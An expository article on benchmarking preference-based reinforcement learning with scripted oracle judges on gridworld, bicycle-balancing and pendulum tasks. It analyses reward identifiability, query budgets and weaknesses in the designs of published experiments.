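# Benchmarking preference-based reinforcement learning on classic control tasks

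## Learning from comparisons and testing it with a simulated judge

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that produces these rewards, and the choice of numbers can be nearly arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated medical treatment in which earlier researchers had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. There is no medical basis for that exact number, and a different one may lead to a different treatment. A doctor who could not justify −60 may still be able to judge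 which of two treatments is better.

Researchers often test these algorithms on small simulated control problems, such as balancing a bicycle. In most such tests, a program takes the place of the human judge and compares two behaviours using the task's numeric reward. The learning algorithm receives only the program's answers, not the reward.

### The decision process and the learning loop

Such a task is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function δ(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ, and a reward function. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and angular velocity, and the action is the torque at the pivot. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Preference-based methods replace the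 reward function with a set of preferences.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The run stops at the horizon, which is the maximum number of steps, or earlier if it reaches a terminal state such as a fallen bicycle. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Discounting multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.98, step 50 has a little over a third of the weight of the first step.

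In a comparison, the learner asks the judge which of two trajectories is better. The judge answers with a preference for one of them, or a tie if its rule favours neither. Many newer systems compare segments, which are short pieces of trajectories, instead of whole trajectories. The query budget is the number of comparisons that a learner may request.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learning process as a cycle of four steps:

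1. Estimate from the preferences so far a utility function, a numeric stand-in for what the judge values.
2. Improve the policy so that it earns more of this learned utility.
3. Run the new policy to collect new trajectories.
4. Request preferences that involve some of the new trajectories, and return to the first step.

Other designs learn a policy or a ranking of actions directly from the preferences, without a utility. A utility, however, lets the learner score trajectories the judge has never seen, and so learn more from a small query budget.

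### What one preference tells the learner

The simplest utility is linear. A feature vector φ(s) describes each state, and the learner looks for a weight vector w such that w·φ(s) is the worth of being in state s. The utility of a trajectory is then

U(τ) = w·ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ).

The vector ψ(τ) is the discounted sum of the features along the trajectory τ. This form is convenient because the same w can be used to compute both a score for the whole trajectory, which is what the judge evaluates, and the reward at each step, which a reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

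Take a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, and give each square its own feature, so that the weights a, b and c are simply the worth of the three squares. Set γ to 0.9. The first trajectory walks A, B, C. The second dawdles: A, A, B. Their feature sums are

ψ(τ₁) = (1, 0.9, 0.81) and ψ(τ₂) = (1.9, 0.81, 0).

Suppose the judge prefers the first trajectory. Then w·(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) must be positive, which means −0.9a + 0.09b + 0.81c > 0, or b + 9c > 10a. This answer rules out half of all possible weight vectors, including every one in which A is worth more than both other squares. It doesn't determine whether C is better than B, so the learner needs another comparison, such as one between a trajectory that lingers on B and one that lingers on C.

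A hard inequality leaves no room for a judge who makes mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, replaces the inequality with a probability:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)))).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the corridor, the probability of the observed answer is 69% under the weights (0, 0, 1), 52% under (0, 1, 0) and 29% under (1, 0, 0), so the answer makes the last set less likely without ruling it out. The size of the weights now matters as well as their direction. Multiplying (0, 0, 1) by ten raises the probability to 99.97%, as if the judge almost never erred. Some versions control this by multiplying the utility gap by a separate steepness factor. The formula also has other names, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth,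 Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists it as the "sigmoid" likelihood.

In the corridor example, the coefficients −0.9, 0.09 and 0.81 add up to zero, so adding the same constant to the worth of every square doesn't change the comparison. This holds whenever the two trajectories have the same length. Trajectory length therefore matters for test design. If one trajectory ends early, a positive constant favours the longer one and a negative constant the shorter, so the learner also has to get the constant right.

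### Why a program answers, and why the hidden reward keeps score

The program that stands in for the human judge is called an oracle, though some papers call it a scripted or simulated teacher, or a synthetic labeller. In its simplest form, it favours the trajectory with the higher return.

The most obvious reason to use an oracle is that it saves human labor. On the bicycle task, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann needed 26 answers for a single run of the learner. They made 20 runs of each of three versions, which comes to 1,560 answers for one task, before any tuning. An oracle computes each answer with one subtraction. *SENIOR* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to request, replaces the human expert with a scripted teacher to make evaluation faster. An oracle also makes the test repeatable, because a second laboratory with the same code gets the same rule. If one learner beats another,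 the difference can't be due to a more attentive judge.

The oracle's answers all come from the task's own numeric reward, called the true reward, so a learner that learned perfectly from them would act to maximise that reward. Experimenters can therefore score the finished policy by its average true return, with no further judging. They can also use this score to compare the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained directly on the reward. *SENIOR* treats such an algorithm as the upper limit of performance, but this limit can be exceeded. Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that Christiano and colleagues, who trained neural networks from preferences in 2017, beat conventional learners with access to the numeric reward in several tasks.

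A high score shows that the learner recovered a reward that a programmer had already written, or one close enough to act on. It doesn't measure how well the learner would do with people's answers.

### The four tasks and the reasons for them

In the gridworld, an agent moves around a five-by-five board whose squares carry different rewards. In bicycle balancing, it keeps a moving bicycle upright by shifting the rider's weight and turning the handlebars. In pendulum swing-up, it has to swing a hanging pendulum upright. The acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a pivot and has a motor only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the arm's tip above a set height.

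Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann ran one learner on all four tasks. They call the gridworld interesting because it is easy to control but its similar rewards are hard to reconstruct from preferences, and they also used it for a direct comparison with an algorithm Akrour and colleagues published in 2014. They describe the acrobot as particularly hard for preference learning because few random trajectories reach the target height in time, and they could also compare their result with an earlier one under the same setup. They give no reason for choosing the bicycle or the pendulum.

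Two more reasons are easy to infer, though the researchers do not state them. First, simulating these tasks takes little computation and needs no robot. One step of an acrobot is a few lines of arithmetic. The full experiment still took substantial computing time, most of it spent fitting the policy, and on the acrobot the researchers halved the number of runs and tested only one version of their learner because time was short. Second, good controllers already existed. Åström and Furuta, for instance, had published an energy-based method for swinging up a pendulum in 2000. When a task has a known solution, a learner's failure is more likely to come from how it handles preferences than from the task being impossible.

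Comparability, the paper's stated reason, is a weaker reason than it sounds. The paper warns that its own bicycle results are not directly comparable with Akrour's, because the two algorithms had different information and different kinds of policy. The 2017 survey warns more generally that papers using tasks of the same name tend to differ in noise, features or action limits.

### The learner of 2016

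The study is a decade old and its methods are mostly no longer used, but it shows every part of such an experiment and is small enough to follow.

It estimates the utility in two ways. The one that needs less computation is a linear program, which keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises a sum over all preferences. Each preference contributes its utility gap if the weights satisfy it and twice its (negative) gap if they violate it. For the single preference in the corridor, the solution is a = −1, b = 1, c = 1. Square B gets the maximum weight, although the evidence about it is slight, because nothing else lowers it.

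The Bayesian alternative starts from a Gaussian prior centred on zero and scores each weight vector mainly by how many preferences it satisfies, with a small sigmoid term for the size of the gaps. With n preferences, the sigmoid term has weight 1/n, so satisfying one more preference is always worth more than widening the margin on the others. In the linear program, by contrast, a wide margin on one preference can offset a small violation of another. No closed formula gives the resulting Bayesian distribution over weights, so it was approximated with 100,000 samples, after another 100,000 were discarded as warm-up. The experiments used both the most likely sample and the average. In the corridor, the average would have the proportions −10 : 1 : 9, a far more cautious value for B than the linear program gives. Sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds, while the linear program took less than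 a tenth of a second.

The learner uses the estimated utility to update its policy. From all its stored transitions, it estimates Q(s, a), the discounted utility to expect after taking action a in state s. It then multiplies the old probability of each sampled action by exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/η), where V(s) is a baseline for the state, and fits a new policy to the result. The value of η is set so that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much they differ, stays below a bound ε. A small ε makes the policy change slowly and keep producing varied trajectories, which make for informative comparisons. It also limits the damage when the first utility estimates, which rest on two or three answers, are wrong.

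Wirth and colleagues collected 10 trajectories in every iteration and requested one preference, between the new trajectory with the highest estimated utility and the best one so far. They kept the preferred trajectory for the next comparison. In the first iteration, they requested two preferences on randomly chosen trajectories because no utility estimate existed yet. They made 20 runs per task, except for 10 on the acrobot, and plotted the median with the upper and lower quartiles.

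The researchers did not tune the number of preferences per iteration, reasoning that this would burden a real expert. They did, however, hand-tune ε, the steepness of the sigmoid and the width of the prior on the preference tasks themselves. With a human judge, every setting they tried would have required a new round of answers, and the published query counts do not include the queries used for tuning.

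The other detail is the discount factor. The oracle compared undiscounted returns, while the paper's ψ(τ) includes a discount, with γ = 0.98. The survey, which shares all three authors, says every approach uses γ = 1 for the utility of a trajectory. The difference is large in a 500-step episode, because with γ = 0.98 a state at step 200 has less than 2% of the weight of the first. The two texts cannot both be right about this learner, so a replication has to choose one value and report it.

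In his dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) returned to the same four tasks with a revised learner. He kept only the sigmoid in the likelihood, compared four rules for choosing the next comparison, and raised the number of runs to 30.

### Which tasks researchers use now

This choice of tasks was ordinary at the time. The 2017 survey found that outside robotics and board games, nearly all approaches used classic toy problems with preferences computed from returns. Common tasks included mountain car (an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley), cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), the bicycle, the pendulum and the acrobot. The best algorithms needed 5 to 40 preferences to solve such a task. The survey also notes that Christiano and colleagues had already moved on to Atari games and simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics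 engine, which took several hundred preferences.

Eight papers from 2025 and 2026 are too few to measure a trend, but at least four of them use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *SENIOR* tests on six of its tasks, mostly doors and windows. *PAWS* (2026) uses ten, plus four in which a simulated body has to walk or run. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has the arm pick up and push objects. Although the tasks have changed, the oracle still works on the same principle. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for example, derives its synthetic preferences from the total of a handcrafted reward, much as the bicycle studies did.

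Classic control tasks still appear, but in a supporting role. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is mainly theoretical and uses cart-pole to check that its results hold in practice. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs cart-pole with a Meta-World task in which the arm moves a football into a goal. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes mountain car with continuous actions, and reports difficulty finding settings that let soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, learn the task from its numeric reward. A modern baseline can fail even on an old task with a known solution, and outperforming a baseline that fails is weak evidence for a preference learner.

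The learner has changed more than the judge. *PB$^2$* (2025) is a typical example. It trains a population of policies with soft actor-critic and, before requesting any preferences, lets them explore with an artificial reward for reaching rarely visited states. It then starts using its feedback budget and trains a reward model on the answers. This method still follows the four steps of 2016, but with new components. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* drops the cycle. Scripted controllers with added noise generate the trajectories in advance, and the learner works from that fixed dataset.

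Query counts have grown. That paper draws 4,000 segments per training task and forms 2,000 pairs from them. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* creates 256 new pairs at every gradient step in its comparison with soft actor-critic, a rate that no human judge could match. Results at that scale provide little evidence about learning from 26 answers, which was the aim of the older experiments, so the small tasks are still useful for studying it.

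Episode length is another difference to look for. *PAWS* fixes every locomotion episode at 250 steps and removes the rules that normally end an episode early, so that the trajectories being compared are consistent. This removes the unknown constant in the corridor example. It also makes the tasks different from the standard ones of the same name, so their returns are not comparable with published scores for the originals. Wirth and colleagues complained in 2017 that authors were removing terminal conditions from familiar tasks, which made fair comparison impossible.

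The newest kind of simulated judge is an AI model that compares images instead of computing a return. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes prompts for the model to decide which of two images of the cart and pole is closer to the goal. The model should reply 0 or 1 to pick the better image, or −1 if it is unsure or finds no difference.

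## Gridworld, where control is easy and the reward is hard to recover

The gridworld comes from *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014). The state is the agent's position on one of 25 squares, and the five actions are up, down, left, right and stay. A move succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A move into a wall always fails. Every trajectory lasts 300 steps.

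The best square is in a corner and has a reward of 1. As Akrour and colleagues show on their conference poster, the reward halves with each step away from it:

| 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1/256 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

The learner isn't given these numbers. It receives a trajectory as 25 counts, the time the agent spent in each square, and estimates one weight per square, as in the corridor example. The true reward also depends only on the square, so the right weights reproduce it exactly, and a crude representation can't cause a wrong answer.

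An agent that knew the rewards would walk to the best corner and stay there. Even from the opposite corner, it would need only eight successful moves, which take 16 steps on average and leave more than 280 steps on the best square. Wirth and colleagues call the task easy to control for this reason, but the squares' similar rewards are hard to tell apart.

### How a correct answer can mislead

Suppose square X gives a reward of 1.0 per step and square Y gives 0.9, and ignore any reward on the way. One trajectory reaches X at step 60 and stays for the remaining 240 steps, for a return of 240. Another reaches Y at step 10 and stays for 290 steps, for a return of 261, so the oracle correctly prefers the second.

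From this answer, the learner can infer only that 290y > 240x, or roughly y > 0.83x, where x and y are the weights of the two squares. The true weights satisfy this, but so do x = −1 and y = 1. The 2016 linear program would choose the second pair because it makes the utility gap as wide as the program's limits allow. The learner then mistakes the worse square for the better one and sends the agent to Y. The agent will spend most of its next trajectories there, so comparing two of them will give little information about X.

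To correct the error, the learner needs to compare two trajectories that go to different places in the same number of steps. If both arrive at step 10, the returns are 290 and 261, so the oracle's answer implies that x > y. Given this answer and the earlier one, the linear program sets x to 1, and any value of y from 0.83 to 1 is equally optimal.

Discounting can do more damage, because it can make an error-free answer rule out the true reward. Suppose the first trajectory reaches X at step 30, so that its return of 270 beats the second's 261. A learner that computes its feature sums with γ = 0.98, as in the 2016 paper's formula, counts 27.2 discounted steps on X for the first trajectory and 40.7 on Y for the second. The preference for the first trajectory then implies that y is less than 0.67x, when the true ratio is 0.9.

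On the actual board, the best square is worth twice as much as its neighbours, which makes a reversal at the top less likely. If one trajectory settles on a neighbour at step 10, the other loses only if it reaches the best corner after step 155. An agent that moves at random may well take that long, but one that has learned anything useful will not. Among the worst squares, the gaps are tiny. Spending all 300 steps on a square worth 1/128 instead of 1/256 adds about 1.2 to the return, which the agent could gain in little more than one step on the best square. A comparison can therefore show which of two poor squares is better only if the trajectories are almost equal in everything else.

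### Which errors change the policy

Fortunately, the differences that are hardest to recover are also the least important. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Akrour and colleagues used for planning, staying forever on a square worth r earns r/(1 − 0.95) = 20r. The value of a square that is k moves from the best corner, for an agent that heads straight there, follows from the value of the next square on the way:

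Vₖ = (rₖ + 0.475 Vₖ₋₁) / 0.525, with V₀ = 20.

The 0.475 is the discount factor times the 50% chance that the move succeeds. The value seven moves from the corner is 11.1, so an agent on the worst square should leave as long as 20r is below 11.1, which means r < 0.55. The true r is 0.004, so if the other weights are correct, a learner can overestimate it more than a hundredfold without changing the optimal policy. The margin is much smaller next to the best corner, where overestimating a reward of 0.5 as slightly above 1 is enough to make the agent stop one square short.

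Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this distinction in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all of those functions lead to the same result. If the purpose is only to find a good policy, the functions need only share their optimal policies.

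Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a judge who makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula reveals more than a judge who makes none. By asking the first judge the same question many times, the learner can infer the size of the utility gap from the share of answers for each side. An error-free judge reveals only the order, which is not enough when actions have random outcomes. Knowing that trajectory A is better than B, and B is better than C, doesn't settle whether an action that always leads to B is better than one that leads to A or C with equal probability. They also find that most kinds of data contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons are an exception. This exception applies to the gridworld, which has an error-free oracle and moves that fail half of the time.

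It probably matters little here, because trajectories of 300 steps combine the squares in many proportions, and each combination can bound a ratio, as the comparison of X and Y did with 0.83. The theorems are also only a guide, because they assume infinitely long trajectories and discounted returns, and this test has neither.

If answers are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine the rewards of all reachable transitions up to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Φ can be any function of the state that has the same value in every starting state. Potential shaping never changes the optimal policy. On this board, a learner with one weight per square can express only the simplest form of shaping, which adds the same constant to every square's reward. Because all trajectories have the same length,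 the constant doesn't change their ranking.

Most of the ambiguity in a real test must therefore come from the small number of answers. Thirty answers without ties carry at most 30 bits of information, from which the learner has to estimate 25 weights. Skalse and colleagues leave the analysis of finite datasets to future work.

The learner still has to pick one reward from the set that fits, and the choice affects the result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that for a given application some choice is better than an arbitrary member of the set, and may even lie outside it. The linear program gives a reward at the edge of what the constraints allow, while the Bayesian average gives one near the middle, so comparing them partly tests which choice suits this gridworld.

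### What the experiments found

Akrour and colleagues needed about 30 interactions to reach the target behaviour. They call this relatively slow and attribute it to the visit counts, which don't encode which squares are adjacent. Learning that a square is good therefore tells the learner nothing about the next square, although on this board the neighbour's reward is always half or double. Other results in the paper offer some support for this explanation. On cart-pole, where nine overlapping features describe the state, the learner needed two interactions. With a small humanoid robot and separate states like those of the gridworld, it needed 10 interactions for 13 states and 24 for 20 states. This evidence is confounded, because the robot's target was also twice as far away in the larger version.

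Features that share information between neighbouring cells would probably reduce the count, because the rewards on this board change smoothly. If the rewards were scattered, such features could make the reward estimates worse. The figure of 30 also comes from an experiment in which the simulated judge sometimes answered wrongly.

Wirth and colleagues used an error-free oracle and plotted results for up to 25 preferences. Their linear program did best, ahead of both Bayesian versions and the 2014 algorithm. They conclude that solving an approximate problem exactly is more useful than solving a better-specified one by sampling. Extra tuning doesn't explain the result, because the linear program has no prior or steepness to tune. But the linear program and the Bayesian versions differ in both what they optimise and how they solve it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

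The lead over the 2014 algorithm is harder to interpret. The paper presents the 2014 algorithm's curve as Akrour and colleagues' result, and all the gridworld settings they published included a judge who could err. Unless the curve comes from a separate error-free run, which the paper does not mention, some of the gap may be due to the judge's errors. The learners also had different amounts of experience. The 2014 algorithm estimated the board's dynamics from 1,000 random transitions and showed the judge one new trajectory at a time. The 2016 learner collected 10 trajectories per iteration, which is 3,000 transitions on this board. Counting only preferences leaves out these transitions, which are easy to collect on a simulated board but would not be on a robot.

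The vertical axis labels on the 2016 plot stop at 4, but a good policy has an undiscounted return above 280. The plotted "reward" must be on a different scale, which the paper doesn't explain, so a replication can compare the order of the curves but not their heights.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth's 2017 dissertation, has more informative results on the same board, again without judge errors. His revised learner reached a good policy at every limit on policy change he tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, which fits the view that control is easy here. The choice of comparisons mattered more, and two rules for choosing them clearly did better than the others. One picks the trajectory whose comparison with the current best is expected to change the learner's beliefs about the weights most. The other picks the trajectory expected to lead to the highest utility once the judge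 has answered, but it had trouble converging in its weaker runs, as did a simpler rule that always picks the trajectory with the highest estimated utility.

Wirth also added an optimism bonus to the learned utility of each square, proportional to the uncertainty about its weight. This makes the agent visit squares that might be better than they seem. Without the bonus, the lower quartile of runs was worse and the policy could settle on a suboptimal solution, as in the example of X and Y, where the agent stays at Y and never produces the comparison that would correct the mistake. Wirth tuned the size of the bonus, so the result may overstate the benefit of an untuned one.

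### Training a new policy from the learned reward

All of these results measure the policy, not how close the learned weights are to the true ones, even though the task was chosen because its reward is hard to recover. A learner can have a good policy and a bad reward, because the policy was trained while the reward was still changing and may never visit the squares where the final weights are wrong.

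McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch and scored that policy with the true reward. One environment is a gridworld with two rooms joined by a small doorway, where the agent earns reward by staying in the inner room. They trained a neural network on simulated preferences to learn the reward. Some of the new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

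The original policy had usually stayed inside, so the preferences contained little information about the outer room. The network could therefore assign high rewards there by accident, and a new policy optimising the frozen reward would collect them. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the accidental peaks shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

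A linear learner can have the same problem. If both trajectories in every comparison spend equal time on a square, its weight has no effect on the linear program's objective, and the solver may return any value from −1 to 1. With the Gaussian prior, the average weight for such a square would be zero.

Retraining takes very little compute on a board of 25 squares. An exact planning method such as policy iteration can compute the best policy for the frozen weights, and the experimenter can then score it from every starting square, including those the learner rarely visited. If it scores lower than the original policy, this suggests that the weights are wrong in a way that affects the policy.

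### When to use a gridworld

A gridworld suits experiments on estimating the utility or choosing comparisons, because the experimenter can compute the optimal policy exactly, inspect every weight and trace a failure to a particular answer. The rewards are also easy to change. Making the two best squares nearly equal and far apart, for instance, would be a harder test of recovery than the original board.

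The gridworld cannot test whether a learner copes with continuous states and actions, where it has to generalise from the states it has seen. It also barely tests exploration, since every square has a reward and none is more than eight moves away. Because every trajectory lasts 300 steps, it cannot test whether a learner gets the constant right. Some failures of retraining also do not appear on small boards. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original policy more between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the newly trained policies worse. They found no significant effect of this kind in their gridworlds.

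## Bicycle balancing and pendulum swing-up

Unlike the gridworld, the bicycle and pendulum tasks have continuous states. The bicycle starts close to its target position and the agent has to keep it there, while the pendulum starts as far from upright as possible and the agent has to swing it up.

### The bicycle simulator

The simulated bicycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance and then to ride to a goal. The preference studies discussed here use only the balancing task, in the version that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003.

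The state consists of the bicycle's tilt from vertical, the angle of its handlebars, and the angular velocity of each. The agent controls the torque on the handlebars and how far the rider shifts to the side, up to 2 cm. The bicycle counts as fallen when its tilt exceeds π/15, or 12 degrees.

Wirth's dissertation gives the equations of motion for a forward speed of 10 km/h and a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the handlebars stay straight, the equation for the tilt ω reduces to

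ω̈ = 4.62 sin(ω + arctan(d / 0.94)),

where d is the rider's displacement in metres. At the maximum of 0.02, the arctangent is only 1.2 degrees. Leaning can therefore cancel a tilt of up to 1.2 degrees, a tenth of what counts as a fall, and the agent has to correct anything larger by steering.

The equation also implies that, with the rider centred, a small uncorrected tilt grows by a factor of about cosh(2.15t) in t seconds. A bicycle that starts one degree off vertical is tilted 1.6 degrees after 50 steps and falls at about step 148. An initial tilt of only 0.04 degrees causes a fall within 300 steps.

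These equations contain no random disturbance, so a bicycle that starts exactly upright and is left alone never falls. The dissertation gives the upright position as the starting state, so a policy that does nothing gets a perfect score unless the simulator's code adds noise. Anyone replicating the task should check whether it does.

### Half a second or five minutes

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used the bicycle as one of four test tasks. Akrour and colleagues used it in 2014 and Wirth and colleagues in 2016. All three studies call the task bicycle balancing, but their versions have little in common beyond the simulated physics:

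| | Wilson and colleagues | Akrour and colleagues | Wirth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 discrete | continuous | continuous |
| Policy | 100 weights | neural network, 210 weights | Gaussian process, 400 centres |
| Judge compares | 300-step segments | whole trajectories | whole trajectories |
| Episode length | 30,000 steps | up to 30,000 steps | 50 steps |
| Riding time per episode, at 0.01 s per step | 5 minutes | up to 5 minutes | half a second |

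The agent chooses from five discrete actions (steer left, steer right, lean left, lean right or do nothing), so it cannot steer and lean at once.

The episode length changes what the task tests. After 50 steps, or half a second, a bicycle that starts tilted by one degree and gets no correction is still far from falling. Leaning as far as possible throughout, from an upright start, produces a tilt of only 0.8 degrees. Unless the bicycle starts badly tilted, the agent can fall in this time only by steering badly. The 50-step version therefore tests whether the learner can find a policy that keeps the tilt small for half a second. A good score doesn't show that the bicycle would still be upright three seconds later.

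Three hundred steps are enough to identify a controller that doesn't correct its errors. Akrour and colleagues observed that controllers tend either to fall before step 300 or to keep the bicycle upright until step 30,000. This is probably because an uncorrected error grows into a fall within a second or two, and a controller that has handled three seconds of errors will mostly meet the same states again.

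The remaining 29,700 steps therefore add little information about whether a controller can balance, though they take about 100 times as much simulation as the first 300. They do measure how steadily a successful controller rides. The true utility in the 2014 study is one minus the squared tilt, averaged over the trajectory, so two controllers that both last five minutes can still get different scores. A sensible compromise is to learn from 300-step segments, as Wilson and colleagues did, and to run the full 30,000 steps only when scoring the final policy.

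The rewards differ too. In the 2012 study, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the tilt at every step and a fixed penalty for falling. Wirth's dissertation uses the 2014 formula. With that formula, a 50-step episode without a fall has a return between 47.8 and 50, but the vertical axis of the 2016 plot runs from −100 to 0. The 2016 experiment must have used a different reward, which the paper doesn't give. Episodes in the dissertation are also longer, at 30,000 steps, so its bicycle results do not extend those of 2016, even though both come from the same researcher.

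### Most starting positions are hopeless

Wilson and colleagues asked the judge to compare two segments that begin in the same state, so any difference between them comes from the policies and from chance. The method requires a simulator that the experimenter can set to any state.

For the bicycle task, the researchers sampled only starting states close to balance, because choosing them at random would have failed. Most combinations of tilt, handlebar angle and velocities lead to a spiral from which no policy can recover. The agent's actions then have little effect on the trajectory, so good and bad policies look nearly the same and the judge's answer provides little information about either.

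That choice builds knowledge of the task into the experiment. Akrour and colleagues object that knowing in advance which starting states are interesting takes considerable expertise. Their own learner works without this knowledge, but its judge has to watch whole trajectories. They concede that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

Starting near balance also makes the task easier. Wilson and colleagues point out that in these states poor policies are easy to tell from better ones, and the better ones are not rare. Even randomly chosen comparisons are therefore informative.

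They compared random selection with two active methods. Query by disagreement draws two policies from the learner's current beliefs and requests a comparison if their segments are expected to differ enough. Expected belief change picks the comparison whose answer should change those beliefs most, as one of the two best rules on the gridworld did. It took about ten times as long to compute.

Both active methods did only slightly better than random selection on the bicycle, whereas on mountain car random selection needed more than 500 comparisons to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The researchers attribute the small gain on the bicycle to the long segments and the restricted starting states. The reliability of this gain depends on the number of runs, which is given as 20 in the text but 50 in the figure caption.

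Wirth's dissertation found similar results with a different learner and continuous actions. Its four selection rules performed almost identically on the bicycle, and five answers were usually enough to converge. The limit on how far the policy could change in each iteration also had little influence.

The bicycle is therefore a poor task for testing rules that select comparisons. A new rule's failure to show an advantage there is almost no evidence against it, since rules that differ clearly on other tasks also perform alike on this one. The bicycle is more useful for checking whether a learner can handle continuous states and actions at all.

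### Fifteen answers against twenty

Akrour and colleagues needed about 15 interactions on average to solve the bicycle task in the setting they call low-noise. They report about 20 for the 2012 study, although that learner had only five actions. They argue that their method needs fewer interactions because it estimates a utility with a fifth as many parameters as the policy that the older method estimates directly.

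This may be right, but the experiments don't isolate it. The two methods also show the judge very different amounts of riding per answer. Twenty comparisons of two 300-step segments show two minutes of riding in total. In the 2014 setup, the judge sees only one new trajectory per interaction, but fifteen of them can add up to 75 minutes if none ends in a fall. For a human judge watching in real time, the 2014 setup could easily take longer despite using fewer queries.

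The oracles also followed different rules. The 2012 oracle tended to prefer the segment closer to what a hand-designed target policy would have done, while the 2014 oracle compared utilities. Both could make mistakes. Because the setups differ so much, a gap of five answers is not evidence that one algorithm is more efficient.

The count of 15 also excludes the search for a policy. Akrour and colleagues first tried least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the value of each action, but it didn't produce a decent controller with the learned utility. They then switched to CMA-ES, which improves the 210 network weights by testing many variants in the simulator.

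Wirth and colleagues compared only versions of their own learner on the bicycle task. They describe the linear program and the Bayesian average as performing almost equally well, and conclude that complex Bayesian methods are probably unnecessary for this task. This conclusion may not hold for longer rides, because a 50-step episode demands so little.

### Why the pendulum has to swing

The torque in pendulum swing-up is too weak to lift the hanging pendulum directly. The agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth, pushing in the direction of motion each time, as a child does on a swing. Each push adds energy until the pendulum reaches the top.

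A widely used version is in Gymnasium, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks. The documentation of its predecessor, Gym, limits the torque u to between −2 and 2. A PyTorch implementation with the same cost shows how the state changes. At every step of length Δt, the angular velocity increases by

(3g/(2l) · sin θ + 3u/(ml²)) Δt,

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, l the length and g the acceleration of gravity. With m and l set to 1 and Gymnasium's default gravity of 10, gravity contributes 15 sin θ and the strongest torque contributes 6. The torque can therefore hold the pendulum still at most 24 degrees from the bottom.

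With a constant push from rest, momentum carries the pendulum to about 49 degrees before it swings back. If the agent reverses the torque at that point, the pendulum reaches about 122 degrees on the other side, and after a second reversal it can pass the top. The agent has to move away from the goal before it can get near it, which makes exploration harder than in the bicycle task.

The difficulty of pendulum swing-up depends on the ratio of torque to gravity. In Wirth's dissertation, gravity contributes up to 49 and torque up to 30, in the same units. One push takes that pendulum almost to horizontal, and a single reversal is enough to bring it over the top. Other tasks called "pendulum swing-up" can require a different number of swings.

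### A cost at every step

Gymnasium defines the reward at each step as

r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 u²),

with θ between −π and π. An upright, motionless pendulum with no torque earns 0, and the lowest possible reward is −16.27. There is no bonus for reaching the top. The agent pays at every step for being away from it.

In preference learning, early policies nearly always fail, and the judge still has to say which failure is better. For example, two 60-step trajectories can both start at the bottom and fail differently. In the first, the agent does nothing, so the pendulum hangs still at θ = π and the return is −60π², or about −592. In the second, the agent applies constant full torque in one direction. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum swings back and forth between the bottom and a point 49 degrees away, for a return of about −441.

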